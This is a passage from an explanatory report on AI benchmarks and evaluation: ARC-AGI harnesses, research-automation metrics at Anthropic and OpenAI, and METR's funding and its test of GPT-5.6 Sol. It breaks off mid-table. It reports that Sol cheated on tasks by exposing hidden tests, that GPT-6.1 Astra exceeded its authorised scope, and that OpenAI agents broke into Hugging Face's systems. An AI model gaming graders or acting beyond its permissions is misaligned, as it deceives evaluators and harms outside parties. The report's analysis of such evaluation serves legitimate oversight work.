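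Scores can be much lower on hidden questions. The program that won the 2020 competition scored 39% on public puzzles but 17% on semi-private ones, according to ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*. Hidden questions offer less protection when they closely resemble the public ones. While testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on the second version, ARC Prize noticed that the model's reasoning matched numbers to the right colours, such as 3 to green, although the prompt had not explained the colour code or mentioned ARC-AGI. ARC Prize concluded that the model had probably trained on a lot of ARC-AGI data, whether or not Google had intended this. It therefore made the hidden games in the third version unlike the public ones.

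The foundation also watches for leaks by comparing scores on public and hidden tasks. For the third version, the foundation's paper describes the hidden games as much harder than the public ones, while its testing policy describes the public ones as harder. This contradiction makes an unusual gap between the scores difficult to interpret.

### Rules and funding

Since November 2025, ARC Prize has recognised a score as verified only if it comes from the foundation's own testing on hidden tasks. Under the ARC Prize testing policy, the foundation publishes results for a model tested before release within 30 days of that release, and sponsors cannot delay them. Staff and board members must disclose any interest in a developer, such as shares or a job offer, and stay out of decisions about testing that developer. Three academics review the foundation's methods, but not each result.

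The foundation's money comes from individuals, other foundations and AI developers, and developers may also donate credits for running their models. It promises to disclose these gifts and gives donors no access to hidden tasks and no say over testing. It still has a conflict of interest, though a smaller one than a developer's, because it depends partly on companies whose models it ranks.

### The two versions of o3

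On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its unreleased o3 model had scored 25.2% on FrontierMath, and the foundation published o3's results on the first ARC-AGI test the same day. Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), reported that o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private tasks within the foundation's $10,000 limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. GPT-4o had scored 5%. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the foundation's paper on the second version, puts the cost of the two runs at about $200 and $20,000 per task.

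The o3 model that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 53% on the same set at its medium reasoning setting. The foundation published its analysis with this lower score that month.

The released o3 was smaller than the December version and ran with much less computing than the most expensive December test. OpenAI had also trained the December version on the public training tasks. The rules allowed this, since the foundation publishes training tasks for developers to use, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* page on GitHub explains for the second version. As with the FrontierMath scores, outsiders can't separate the effects of these differences.

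The December scores were real, and an outside organisation had measured them on hidden questions. But readers could still wrongly assume that they would be able to buy the model that was tested.

### How ARC-AGI-3 turns moves into a score

On the third version, a model earns points for finishing levels and for doing so in few moves:

level score = (moves a good human player needed / moves the model needed)²

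The "good human player" is roughly the median among the people who finished the level. If that person needed 10 moves, a model that needed 20 scores 25% on the level, and one that needed 100 scores 1%. A model that beats the human gets a small bonus. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the fifth is worth five times as much as the first. A model that matches the human on the first four levels and fails the fifth scores 67% for the game.

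A model could therefore score 62.7% by finishing every level with about 26% more moves than the human, or by matching the human on some levels and failing others, so the score is not the percentage of games it won. The second case is more likely for recent models, because ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that leading models tend to play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game.

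### What a model remembers between moves

When the foundation launched the third version, it wanted to measure official scores without any special harness. It would tell every model, in the same short prompt, that it was playing a game and should try to win, and it would provide no extra tools.

The foundation had good reason to distrust special harnesses. It had paid researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tested those harnesses on the others. With a harness from Duke University, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. To show how little a public score can mean, the foundation also released a harness that scores 100% on all the public games just by replaying human players' moves.

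At launch, the best model scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%, and OpenAI investigated why it hadn't scored higher. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes this to the official software. After every move, the software discarded the model's private reasoning, the thinking a model does before it replies. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the software also deleted the oldest parts.

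OpenAI changed both settings and tested Sol on the public games, where its score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on those games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but the foundation measured Opus 5's score on the hidden games.

In a reply that The Decoder quotes, Chollet ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepted general-purpose settings that any API customer can use and that were not designed for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" if companies used different settings, but thought this acceptable as long as the foundation reported the settings and the cost.

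### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

The foundation put this into practice in September, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company, the model can carry forward only the notes that it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for managing a long conversation. For Astra, it works like this:

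1. The harness sends the model the current state of the game, and the model reasons privately and chooses a move.
2. The harness makes the move and collects the new state of the game.
3. With the next request, the harness also passes on the model's earlier private reasoning, in a form that the foundation can't read, so the model can continue from its earlier plans.
4. When the conversation gets too long, the software replaces the earlier part with a summary instead of deleting it, a process called compaction.

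ARC Prize tested Astra on the semi-private games at six reasoning settings:

| Reasoning setting | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost (rounded) | Adapter cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
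| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best scores with each harness and come from different reasoning settings. Scores were much higher with the adapter in every row, and its runs also cost less. At the maximum setting with the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

In the bottom row, reasoning was set to "none", so there should have been little private reasoning to pass on, yet the adapter still added more than 60 points. Compaction or some other part of the adapter may therefore matter more than OpenAI's explanation suggests, but the foundation doesn't separate the effects.

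The testing policy limits each run on the semi-private set to $10,000, but all twelve of Astra's runs cost more. According to the notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the leaderboard shows only systems that cost less than $10,000. The foundation published the costs in its post on Astra but did not say who paid them.

### Did Astra "saturate" the test?

OpenAI quoted the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, calling Astra "the best model we've ever tested". The company also claimed that Astra's 99.9% had "saturated" ARC-AGI-3, meaning it had reached the limit of what the benchmark could measure. That is true of the adapter score, but Astra was still 37 points short on the Standard harness. The foundation believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games on that harness.

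ARC Prize called Astra a major step forward and agreed that it had met this test's standard, but was "not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which makes them much simpler than most real work.

Many news reports, including an early one by the news site TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW later pointed out in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. The proper comparison is between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7%, both on the Standard harness, which is still an eightfold increase in two months.

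By November 2026, several models were at or near the maximum. ARC Prize lists 100.00% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The list gives only one ARC-AGI-3 score per model. GPT-6's score of 99.95% matches its adapter run, so the other scores this high probably also come from adapters. If so, adapter scores can no longer show which leading company is ahead.

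### Which harness is fairer?

The case for the Standard harness is that it holds the software constant. If Google's and OpenAI's models each run with their own developer's memory features, a difference in score could come from the models or the software. A common harness also makes it harder for a developer to tune its software to a particular test.

But a common harness can favour some models over others. OpenAI trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning and does the same in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. Software that discards the reasoning therefore tests Sol or Astra in a setup that few of OpenAI's customers would use. It also puts the models at an odd disadvantage in a comparison with people, who can remember what they were thinking a move ago. Human testers did not have a scratch pad, though, so neither harness quite matches the conditions they played under.

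The adapter gives the developer more control over the test. The foundation can't read the reasoning that OpenAI's system carries from one move to the next, so it has to trust that the system does only what OpenAI describes. The Standard harness doesn't fully avoid this problem either, because the foundation can't see whether a developer's model uses tools on the developer's own servers. The adapter seems less worrying than a harness built for the test, since any paying customer can use the adapter's features.

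Publishing both scores is sensible, and the foundation has promised to label each one. Epoch AI distinguishes between comparing models and finding out what the best systems can do, and the two scores serve those two purposes. Neither score reflects everything that outside software can do. Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, claims that its own harness let Claude Opus 5 solve every level, partly by letting it write and run code. The foundation still lists Opus 5 at 30.16%.

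### Partial credit on OSWorld 2.0

Scoring rules can affect results as much as harnesses do. OpenAI launched Astra as "the world's best computer use model" and published a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of tasks carried out on a computer. That score included partial credit for unfinished tasks, while the best result in the benchmark's own paper, 20.6%, counted only fully completed tasks.

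Suppose each task has four equally weighted steps: finding an invoice, copying the total into a spreadsheet, saving the file and emailing it. An agent that did everything except send the email on every task would score 75% with partial credit, but 0% if only finished tasks counted.

A model with a partial-credit score of 72.6% could have finished as many as 72.6% of the tasks, if it earned nothing on the rest, or almost none, if it nearly finished most of them. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the gap between 72.6% and 20.6% comes from a better model and how much from a more generous scoring rule.

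Partial credit is a reasonable way to score long tasks because it separates a model that nearly succeeds from one that gets nowhere. ARC-AGI-3 also gives credit for unfinished games, but the foundation applies the same rule to every model. To compare OpenAI's score with the paper's, by contrast, a reader needs to know the share of tasks that the model finished. That share matters more than partial credit to a customer who needs a task completed, such as sending an invoice.

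## Measures of AI research automation that only the laboratories can take

Anyone who doubts a model's score on GPQA Diamond can pay for access and run the questions again. It is much harder to check a developer's claims about how much of its own research its models now do, because the evidence is the company's own code, experiments and staff messages. Anthropic argued in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks can't show how far AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this takes direct evidence from inside companies like Anthropic.

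That evidence matters to outsiders because models that help build better models could speed up progress so much that safety work can't keep pace. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claims to have reached it, but in September 2026 both published figures on how much of their research is now done by AI.

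### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much of the company's AI research and development (R&D) its model Claude performs. It uses a scale that Epoch AI devised, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* describes the main levels:

- AL0: AI takes no part.
- AL3: AI does large portions of a task under close human direction.
- AL4, or "leads": AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises.
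- AL5: AI finds a problem, works out what to do, then builds, tests and deploys a solution with no human involved.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether removing duplicate web pages from the training data improves a small model. At AL3, she tells Claude which script to write, checks the script and tells Claude which runs to start. At AL4, she asks Claude to find out whether the change helps, and reviews its answer. Claude can therefore "lead" work on a question that a person chose.

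Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It worked at AL3 or above on more than 90% of the work and at AL5 on none, so more than 64% was at AL3. The 26% figure therefore depends heavily on where the raters draw the line between close direction (AL3) and supervision (AL4). If they had moved one in ten of the AL3 tasks up a level, it would have been about 32%.

Anthropic compiled the index from internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to rate the work, so Claude was in effect judging how much Claude had done. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges the risk in this self-rating and the lack of a standard method. A small, constant upward bias in the ratings could not produce a rise from under 1% to 26%. A change in the records could explain part of the rise, for example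 if agents now write up more of their own work than they did in February, but the rise is too steep to dismiss.

Outsiders could check the 26% figure without making Anthropic's secrets public. Reviewers bound by a confidentiality agreement would draw a random sample of the rated tasks and rate them again without seeing the original ratings. About 300 tasks would be enough to estimate the share to within five percentage points. Anthropic would also need to publish the instructions it gave its raters so that other developers could use the same ones.

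### OpenAI's automated research intern

According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that the company aimed to have an AI assistant working at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met the first deadline. It defines an intern as a system that "can carry out well-defined research tasks" under a person's direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the assessment.

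The definition also gives no required success rate, so a system that "can carry out" such tasks might succeed on nine in ten of them or one in ten. Much of OpenAI's evidence is about how much its staff use agents. By mid-August, its research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. As eWeek points out, this ratio shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges its customers.

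OpenAI also measured success. An AI classifier judged whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and OpenAI excluded cases with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. The definition allows for human direction, so this doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim, but the claim is more modest than the word "intern" suggests.

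According to OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, published on 18 November 2026, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks that would take four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs, 43% for building research infrastructure and 25% for writing the software that serves models to users.

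OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports. For example, if agents always succeed on 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-software tasks, their overall success rate is 52% when researchers delegate equal numbers of each. It rises to 68% when researchers delegate four monitoring tasks for every software task, although the agents are no better. Changes in delegation can also lower the rate, because researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder tasks.

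OpenAI could remove this effect by rerunning each new model on a fixed set of past tasks and having outside engineers grade a sample of the results. The tasks would have to stay out of the training data, or models would memorize the solutions, as they did with SWE-bench.

OpenAI also asked its researchers to say who came up with the main ideas behind its recent models. Those who worked on pretraining, the first stage of training, credited people with all the central ideas for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on the day of the November report, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex. One said the idea was his own but only worked well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later stages of training and on safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models. These are employees' recollections, but a company trying to impress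 investors would be unlikely to publish them.

### How well OpenAI's models predict its own code

In November 2026, OpenAI also published figures that developers normally treat as trade secrets. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, proposed in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that companies compare their models by log-perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token. During pretraining, a model learns to make such predictions on a very large amount of text and code. OpenAI then measures how well it does on a sample of the company's own code that it keeps out of training:

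log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Here N is the number of tokens in the sample, and each p is the probability the model gave the token that actually came next. If a model gives the right token a probability of 50% the first time and 25% the second, its log-perplexity is (0.69 + 1.39) / 2, or 1.04. Lower scores are better, and a score of zero would mean giving every correct token a probability of 100%, which nobody expects to be possible.

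A score can be converted back into a typical probability, the geometric average of all the p's. The conversion here assumes natural logarithms, the usual convention:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began solving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% |
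| Range where Pachocki expects further new capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

The log-perplexity of OpenAI's models has started to improve much faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for METR, fitted two straight lines to the models' scores. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the old rate and less than one at the new rate.

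Pachocki attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only in smaller part to automation, so it does not prove that AI is now speeding up its own development. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) similarly argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of human research to new models all at once. That would produce a sudden fall without any help from AI, and the steep trend might not continue.

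The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same on log-perplexity as GPT-4, despite coming nearly three years later. OpenAI's progress in those years came mostly from later stages of training and from models that reason before they answer, and Pachocki concedes that such reasoning doesn't lower the score. A limit on log-perplexity would therefore miss some of the biggest gains in what models can do. Tokenizers, the software that splits text into tokens, also differ between companies, so scores from different developers may not be comparable.

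Microsoft has shown that a shared test is possible by running its own model on OpenAI's sample, with OpenAI's permission, and publishing the score of 0.819 in the table. The two companies use the same tokenizer, so their scores are comparable, but both are self-reported. To check OpenAI's figures, an evaluator would have to run OpenAI's base models (the versions after pretraining and before any later tuning) and confirm that their training data contained no near-copies of the test code. A better test would use text that a neutral organisation writes after the models have finished training. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggests measuring the score in bits per byte of text instead of per token, so that models with different tokenizers could be compared.

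### What outsiders could test

Outsiders can give released models research to do and judge the results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) tested agents on questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two papers are very little evidence, and Anthropic and OpenAI both had stronger unreleased models. But the result fits what OpenAI's own staff say about agents still lacking "research taste".

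In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared OpenAI's and Google's figures on the tasks that agents complete inside those companies with forecasts based on METR's tests of how long a task models can finish. At an 80% success rate, the length of OpenAI's real tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. Naam made little use of Anthropic's figures because the company had not published data of the same detail and quality. Task choice also limits his analysis, since OpenAI's researchers decide what to delegate.

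Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* uses benchmark results to show that progress sped up around the time developers introduced reasoning models, although one of its four measures, built from a set of machine-learning coding tasks, showed no acceleration. Such comparisons can show whether models are improving faster, but not how much of the improvement AI itself caused.

METR came closest to an answer because Anthropic gave its staff access to internal data for eleven weeks, including scores for unreleased models. It published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* summarises the main finding, that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR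 attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

The estimate depends on which models METR counts. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), including models from all developers reduced it to 1.4. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), by another LessWrong user, redrew METR's chart and found that a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, also fitted the data well. An outsider who can see only public models could reasonably conclude that there had been a jump but no lasting acceleration.

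Readers can't settle this from METR's report, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would make the risks worse. That is a serious reason, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's.

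### How developers decide that a model is dangerous

Estimates like METR's also matter for the companies' safety policies. A large developer typically names the capabilities that worry it, such as hacking or speeding up AI research, and sets a threshold for each. Its staff test each new model, and the company decides, possibly with outside advice, whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, the company applies the safeguards its policy requires.

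A developer can restrict a model before confirming its risk level, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, the company had preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework, the level above "High". It required staff to run Astra only in more secure research environments. On 1 September, it confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra*.

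In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

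According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic launched in September, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. That range includes both 1.6 and 2.5, so it doesn't show whether the company was above or below a threshold near two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra judged from the November assessment that Anthropic had crossed it.

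A rough calculation shows how little it takes to move such an estimate across the line. Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model told METR that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If AI speeds up a share s of all research work twelvefold and leaves the rest unchanged, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/12)

The overall speed-up is 1.85 if AI helps with 50% of the work and 2.2 if it helps with 60%. Anthropic's and METR's estimates rest on more than this calculation, and self-reported productivity is often too high. But judging the share to be 60% rather than 50% could decide whether a company thinks it has crossed a twofold speed-up threshold.

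An outsider could check a threshold decision if the company wrote down beforehand which results would count as crossing the threshold and what it would do if the results were unclear. An evaluator would then see all the results, including those for unreleased models, and publish whether it agreed with the decision. METR's review of the August report came fairly close to this, but its effect was limited because METR published it in November, when the models were nearly four months old.

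### Which way the stake pushes

Grill argues that companies gain from good results. Measures of research automation complicate this argument because the same result can help a company with investors but burden it under its safety policy.

The laboratories have reasons to report high figures. Altman had promised an intern by September 2026, and Anthropic was preparing to go public while METR worked there. OpenAI also uses its figures to argue for industry-wide limits on development, and a steep curve helps that argument. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki called on companies to slow down the same weekend that OpenAI announced its intern.

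However, crossing a threshold can hurt a company. In the week after OpenAI restricted Astra, the computing it gave to training experiments on models of that class fell by 59%. OpenAI moved most of that capacity to other models, which made up about 85% of the fall, so the restriction slowed research overall less than the 59% figure suggests. A company would lose more by delaying a product. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters carried in September, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's own staff found this problem even though the company had a commercial reason to find none.

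This is good evidence that OpenAI sometimes acts on unwelcome results, and its reports on research automation show that it sometimes publishes them. But this evidence doesn't show how often OpenAI keeps such results private. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later.

Anthropic's figures lean in the direction that suits the company. Its index used the striking word "leads" for the 26% figure, which makes Claude look impressive. The public speed-up factor, on which its safety policy depends, was just under the threshold, and the doubts about it appeared only in the private version. This could be a coincidence, and METR's own estimate of 1.9 was also below two. But a reader who sees only the public figures has more reason to doubt a low number near a threshold than a low number on a benchmark.

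Anthropic's public share offering gives it another reason to stay silent. thezvi notes that the company is in a "quiet period" until 14 December, during which securities law restricts what it can say, and that it could face legal claims over any figure missing from its prospectus. Anthropic told investors in the prospectus that its call to slow AI development "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". McCandlish has promised a report on the pace of progress inside Anthropic and on where the company stands against its own safety policy.

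## METR, an outside evaluator that relies on developers for access

METR could estimate how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research because Anthropic gave METR's staff access to its internal data. In much of METR's work, developers similarly provide access in exchange for some say over what METR publishes.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It began as ARC Evals, a team inside the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and took its present name in December 2023. It tests models before release, reviews developers' risk reports and investigates incidents. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes an earlier description of its work, which called its tests with developers "informal" and said it didn't yet have formal access commitments. Its agreements to work inside Anthropic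 and OpenAI date from October and November 2026.

### Who pays METR

METR relies mainly on donations and says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it also can't accept donations made by employees of leading developers or at their direction.

Its first large grant, about $17 million, came through The Audacious Project, a funding programme housed at the conference organisation TED. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) describes it as part of roughly $38 million for joint work with RAND on tests for dangerous capabilities. The other donors METR names are:

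- foundations, including the Sijbrandij Foundation, The Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the LaCentra-Sumerlin Foundation, the Astralis Foundation and Expa.org
- pooled funds, such as those of Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, and donors who follow the recommendations of the Survival and Flourishing Fund
- individuals, including David Farhi, Geoff Ralston, Dylan Field, Steve Newman and people from the trading firm Jane Street
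- the AI Security Institute, a British government body.

A small part of METR's income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI.

METR has grown quickly. CNBC (2026) reports that METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024 and announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because donors can pay a commitment over several years. METR still has fewer than 50 full-time staff.

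Unlike METR, some evaluators charge developers for testing. Apollo Research's *Our norms* says that Apollo generally asks developers to pay the market price. Apollo rejects fees that depend on the result and won't take grants or investments from companies it evaluates. It argues that a healthy evaluation industry needs to pay its evaluators fairly, as older industries do. This arrangement is practical, but an evaluator that depends on fees can lose income by upsetting a client. METR avoids that problem by relying on donors.

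METR accepts free computing from developers and has disclosed that this could affect its judgement. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, it wrote that free use of companies' products and its work with unreleased models "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies". It also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some developers' staff, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. These ties are hard to avoid in a small field. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers.

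With its new donations, METR could probably pay for much of its own computing, but it can't get access to an unreleased model unless the developer agrees.

### From tasks to hours

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR measures length by the time a skilled person would need. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this differs from how long the model runs, which might be only minutes for a four-hour task.

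METR first works out how long each task takes a person. It then runs the model on the tasks repeatedly and fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time. One way to write the curve is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 4 hours and k is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks.

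The tasks have to include some that the model usually fails. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes the current set as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a full day. The result for a very capable model therefore depends heavily on a few of the longest tasks, and mistakes in grading those tasks can change the result a lot.

### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

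In June 2026, METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had given METR access to the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's full written reasoning. It had also provided a guide to setting up its Codex harness and answered METR's questions about risk.

METR caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in its usual harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. On one task, Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

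The time horizon depends on how METR scores these attempts:

| Cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest and equals nearly seven weeks of full-time work, although no task in the set takes a person longer than about a day. The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

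A made-up example shows how one set of attempts can produce such different results. Suppose a model tries a sixteen-hour task ten times. It solves the task honestly twice, fails honestly three times and passes by cheating five times. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure (2 of 10), 40% if METR discards those attempts (2 of 5), and 70% if they count as successes (7 of 10). With k set to 1 and no other tasks, the formula gives time horizons of 4, 11 and 37 hours.

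Each rule has a weakness. Counting cheating as failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have solved the task honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Discarding attempts that involved cheating assumes that the remaining ones are typical, but a model may cheat most on the tasks it finds hardest. For Sol, this rule also left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. Counting cheating as success measures how well a model gets past the grader, which matters for security but is weak evidence of whether it can do the work.

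The standard rule seems the best of the three for most purposes, since someone who hires a programmer wants working software, not a way around the tests. But the main reason to let an evaluator choose the rule is that a developer can want a high figure for one purpose and a low one for another, as with measures of research automation. Both figures come from real calculations, so the developer could advertise 270-hour tasks at a launch and cite 11.3 hours when judging the same model against a danger threshold. A rival could quote the 11.3 hours to argue that Sol was behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

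METR had its standard rule before it tested Sol, so it couldn't choose a rule to suit the result. It also published the other two figures, so readers can see how much the rule matters. A developer could do the same, but outsiders would have trouble confirming that it had settled on the rule beforehand, or that it had looked as hard for cheating in its own model as in a competitor's.

METR's own choices also affect the result. It acknowledges that the wording of its tasks and the prompts in its harness can change how often a model cheats. Its rule gives developers a reason to reduce the cheating that METR detects. Training could do this by making models more honest, but it could also make them better at hiding their cheating. METR raises a similar worry about future models that show much less misbehaviour.

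After its own test failed to give a usable answer, METR relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models and had not reached the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. The conclusion is plausible, since nothing else suggested a sudden jump, but it is less independent than one based only on METR's own measurements.

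### What OpenAI could have blocked

METR evaluated Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before publication. METR disclosed the same terms in its evaluation of an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Other evaluators work under similar terms. Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing a company's confidential information without the company's consent.

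METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company would review the evaluation only for confidential information. METR reports that it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. It could also publish anything that depended only on information that had since become public. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

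The confidentiality is reasonable, because developers would share much less if evaluators could publish all of it. But the clause that protects trade secrets also covers unwelcome conclusions that rest on confidential information. OpenAI apparently didn't use it to block such conclusions in June. The only source for this is METR, which had an interest in staying on good terms with OpenAI.

### Six days inside OpenAI

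Those terms mattered more when METR investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents, which got into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI let two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research examine what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms in unusual detail.

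The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI. They ended up spending six, over three visits:

| Visit | Agent transcripts available | Limit on computing use (tokens per minute) |
|---|---|---|
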